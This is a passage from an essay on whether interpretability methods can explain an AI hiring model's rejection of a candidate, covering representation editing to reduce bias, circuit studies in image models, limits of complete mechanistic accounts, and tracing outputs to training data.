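In four open models, changing certain internal representations reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when a CV gave no name and only a college affiliation suggested the applicant's race. The loss in general ability ranged from almost nothing to 3.7 percentage points on a standard test of knowledge. The change in decisions is good evidence that these representations had contributed to them.

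This finding is not a minimalist explanation, since Nora could do little with a direction in a space of several thousand dimensions. It doesn't fit Kasirzadeh's design explanations either, because the representation of gender formed during training and nobody at the developer chose it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, likewise separate what programmers specify before training, including the loss function and the number of layers, from the structure that the network learns, and ask about the learned structure. Kasirzadeh's 2019 definition of the maximalist conception could cover this structure, since it includes the technical and mathematical processes that generate the outcome, but none of the six kinds of explanation in her later paper covers it.

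### Is a complete account possible?

Kästner and Crook argue that society needs this kind of understanding for safety, because methods such as LIME explain only one output at a time and testing can't cover every input a system will receive. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. A saliency map could highlight the label, but would not show why CLIP relied on it. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases. An airport weapons scanner with the same weakness would be dangerous.

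Chris Olah and colleagues worked out in detail how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves. They found that its early layers combine simple edge detectors into lines, and lines into curves. To rule out that the neurons recognised particular curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps, and it responded to images in much the same way. The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences can describe what it does.

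Kästner and Crook answer the worry that large models are too complex by arguing that patterns recur, so researchers need not study every parameter. They admit that the work is expensive, but think that lessons from one model may carry over to others. Their most interesting reply is that the slowness of the work could be useful, because requiring some mechanistic understanding before a risky system goes into use would give democratic politics time to react.

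Experience since then has been less encouraging about explaining whole models. Lindsey announced in a December 2026 update that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how networks work, and towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. Giving a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating internal activity into readable text has gone better, and Anthropic uses monitors based on it, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. According to Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team had already given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more practical goals.

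Some researchers are less cautious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes the working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata works at the company Goodfire and was one of the researchers who studied the curve detectors. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), finds that neurons in language models are predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. If this holds up, it would remove a major obstacle, but researchers would still have to show how a great many neurons together led to "Do not interview."

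Explanations from inside a network can also be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An explanation of Nora's rejection should therefore pass a test like the hand-built curve detector or the edit to the gender direction, in which researchers change part of the network and check whether its behaviour changes as they predicted.

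The case for complete understanding has thus weakened since 2024, and the case for partial understanding has strengthened. Karvonen and Marks reduced the bias without knowing how the rest of the network worked, but they needed access to its activations. Company X would not have that access if it used a commercial model over the internet, so it would have to ask the developer to examine the activations.

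### Tracing an answer to its training text

Editing the gender direction does not show why the models favoured women. Since removing the phrases about diversity made little difference, the cause may lie in the pretraining text or later training.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which traces the output of language models to trillions of tokens of training text by finding word-for-word matches. It works for models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes their training data. Outsiders can't run the same search on a model whose developer keeps the training text private.

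A match shows where a phrase occurs, not what caused a decision. "May leave soon" probably appears in thousands of articles on recruitment, and deleting any one of them would probably not change Nora's result. If the model had answered only "no", there would be nothing useful to search for. Influence functions address the causal question more directly, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that the top results were unreliable even for language models trained on far less text.

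Nobody can yet tell Nora which training documents led a large language model to reject her. Company X could more easily find out whether a model trained on different text would have given her an interview.
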